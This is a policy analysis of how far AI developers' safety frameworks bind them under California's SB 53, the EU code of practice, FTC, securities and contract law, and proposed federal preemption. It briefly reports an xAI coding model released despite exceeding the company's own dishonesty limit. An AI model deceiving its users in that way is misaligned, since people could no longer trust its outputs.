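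SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks a rule in its safety framework while that rule is in force, so Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is a little harsh in concluding that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". If SB 53 had applied in August 2025 and covered xAI, the company could have faced a penalty for releasing a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. It could have avoided the penalty by raising the limit first. The law gives companies a reason to amend a rule openly instead of ignoring it, but not a reason to keep it.

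The law could also help settle disputes about what a framework means. A new interpretation is not obviously a "modification", so a developer might not have to announce it. But if the attorney general chose to sue, a court could decide, after the event, whether the developer had complied with the text. Nobody else can seek the penalty. Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents may be the only people who know that a developer has started to read a rule differently. They can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation.

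The EU code goes further by imposing a separate duty that a signatory cannot remove by editing its framework. Even if a signatory changed "will stop" to "will consider stopping", the code would still bar it from proceeding with developing, releasing or using a model unless it had found the risks acceptable. A signatory must also keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", so weakening it until it fell behind current practice would breach the code, however well the company explained the change.

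Signatories still have a lot of discretion, because they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code requires them to justify those criteria, define measurable levels of risk for the main dangers, and include a safety margin, but it does not fix the size of the margin. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, and a company could now satisfy the code with a smaller buffer if it persuaded the AI Office that the size was appropriate. If several leading companies loosened the same rule, they could also argue that the state of the art had changed.

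The code's only deadline before a release requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The code's measure on updates sets no minimum period between a change and a release. A similar two-week rule for updates would have covered Anthropic's change to its security standard, which came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

Signatories must also review at least once a year whether they have followed their framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them. Anthropic did this voluntarily in 2024, when it disclosed four shortfalls.

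### Why Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents

Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with California's SB 53 when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers both SB 53 and the EU code.

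| Document | When the company must stop | How it can revise the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | It must delay highly capable models in two situations involving competitors. | The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect. |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | It has levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them, according to Gallagher. | SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish material changes and a justification within 30 days. |
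| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. | The chief executive or a delegate approves changes, and the board can reverse them. There is no fixed notice period. |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | It does not include the promise to halt at Critical. | The legal department manages updates, and OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days. |

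Both companies made their clearest promises to stop in their voluntary documents. Anthropic's voluntary policy is also stricter than California's law about when the company must publish a change. However, the legal documents cover some dangers missing from the voluntary ones. Anthropic's legal document includes cyberattacks, which are not among the four dangers in its current voluntary policy. OpenAI's includes harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk it dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Legal requirements therefore appear to have widened the list of risks without making the promises to stop any firmer.

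Anthropic explained that its voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI divides its two documents in much the same way. This division makes some sense, because a voluntary policy can include experiments that a company would hesitate to adopt if it could be fined for getting them wrong.

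Gallagher accuses Anthropic of treating the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and expects other companies to do the same. She warns that audits won't solve the problem, because a company can easily pass an audit against a document that requires little.

Anthropic's earlier statements lend some support to her criticism. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices that the law would formalise, and wrote that "all covered models will be legally held to this standard". In December it added that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it openly withdrew its pause commitment from the voluntary policy. This was consistent with the December statement, but a reader of the September statement could reasonably have expected the law to offer more protection.

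SB 53 might apply to the voluntary documents. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both fit that description. California's attorney general could argue that a company must follow every such document it publishes, whatever the document is called. The company would reply that the law requires only one framework and that it has identified which one. No court is known to have decided the question.

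A separate provision, which applies more clearly to both documents, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company told the public it was following its voluntary policy when it knew it wasn't, it could face a penalty even if the policy itself was not enforceable. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind would probably not violate it.

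### Other laws that could protect a commitment

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. It has used this power when companies changed their published policies. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading course, of loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. The company settled the case.

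The FTC could use similar reasoning if an AI developer advertised a safeguard and secretly removed it. It would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital might have chosen a model because of its developer's security standard, but few people subscribe to a chatbot because the company has promised to pause training a future model. The FTC's power to punish deception is well established, but it hasn't been tested against a weakened pause commitment.

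In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry could show whether the FTC regards statements about safety as promises to consumers. But a subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the FTC is not known to have accused either company of deceiving customers by revising a framework.

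Securities law became more relevant to Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. A listed company must not make materially false statements to investors, or leave out material facts when doing so would make its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate this part of the main anti-fraud rule. Investors could therefore have a case if Anthropic secretly lowered a security standard and then told them it met that standard, but their case would be weaker if Anthropic had never mentioned the standard to them.

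Vague promises are also hard to enforce under securities law. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders after the company's chief executive had violated its code of ethics. The court regarded the code as a statement of aspirations, not of fact. A court might treat a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards the same way, but a numerical limit like xAI's would be harder to dismiss. Shareholders who sue must also show that they lost money, and weakening a framework could raise the share price if it avoids an expensive delay. Securities law therefore works better against companies that lie about their commitments than against those that weaken them.

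A contract can give more direct protection, because a company usually cannot change one without the other side's agreement. For example, a bank's contract could require a developer to give 60 days' notice before weakening the security standard for a model the bank uses, and allow the bank to leave without penalty if it objects. Courts routinely enforce such clauses. But a published framework does not normally become part of a customer's contract unless the contract refers to it, and no developer is known to have promised a customer that it will pause training.

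Governments can also obtain binding promises from developers. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general protects the authority of the company's safety committee, but it does not prevent changes to the text of the Preparedness Framework.

A government contract could also weaken a commitment. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose a federal agency's contract requires a developer to deliver a model by 1 June, but the developer's framework forbids delivery until new safeguards are ready. The developer could argue that California can't penalise it for breaking the framework. The scope of this exception is untested.

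### What the current proposals would change

Congress could override the state rules on changing a framework, which are disclosure rules. If it did so without enacting an equivalent, developers might no longer have to announce and justify a weakening. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After several days of criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

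The draft would also allow the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. A developer could not escape a court order by amending its framework. But companies set their thresholds to give warning before a danger is imminent, so the court's power would not replace an early promise to pause. Critics said that blocking a dangerous model would be much harder under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July.

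In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law should override state law only for the functions that Congress expressly takes over. It also wrote that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law. Under that approach, a customer whom a developer had misled about its safeguards could still sue.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

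- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI development.

None of the five regulates how a company changes its commitments. But under a legal speed limit, the decision to pause would no longer be entirely the company's, and its board could not vote to remove the limit. Evaluators inside the company might also notice when staff started to interpret a rule more loosely, which outsiders usually cannot see.

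Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Such a law would probably let California and New York keep their rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and would accept only the narrowest preemption of state rules for the most advanced models.

### Would legal standards become outdated too quickly?

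SB 53 leaves developers to choose their own thresholds and safeguards. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has called this arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Anthropic likewise wants a federal law that does not "lock in specific technical approaches".

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Only a handful of models met that test when the Act passed. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

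By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to act.

Politics has also limited what the laws require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice had become law.

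Gallagher accepts that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but does not think companies should write their own either. She points to accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an expert nonprofit that writes the rules listed companies must follow. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such system exists yet. A new standard-setter would need experts on the most advanced models, and many of those experts work for the companies it would oversee.

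Ball's argument is strongest against laws that prescribe a particular biology test or a fixed refusal rate, and much weaker against laws about how a company changes its own rules. A legislature could require a company to give 30 days' notice before weakening its framework, provide a redline of the changes, and state plainly whether they make a pause less likely. These requirements don't depend on what the next model can do, so they should not become outdated when it is released.

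New York may be able to adopt some controls on framework changes without a new law. The amended RAISE Act lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting and publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. One example in the Act is requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The office could plausibly define "material modification" and ask for a redline with every change. It would have a harder time justifying the rejection of a change that weakens a framework, because the Act gives it no express power to approve what a framework contains.
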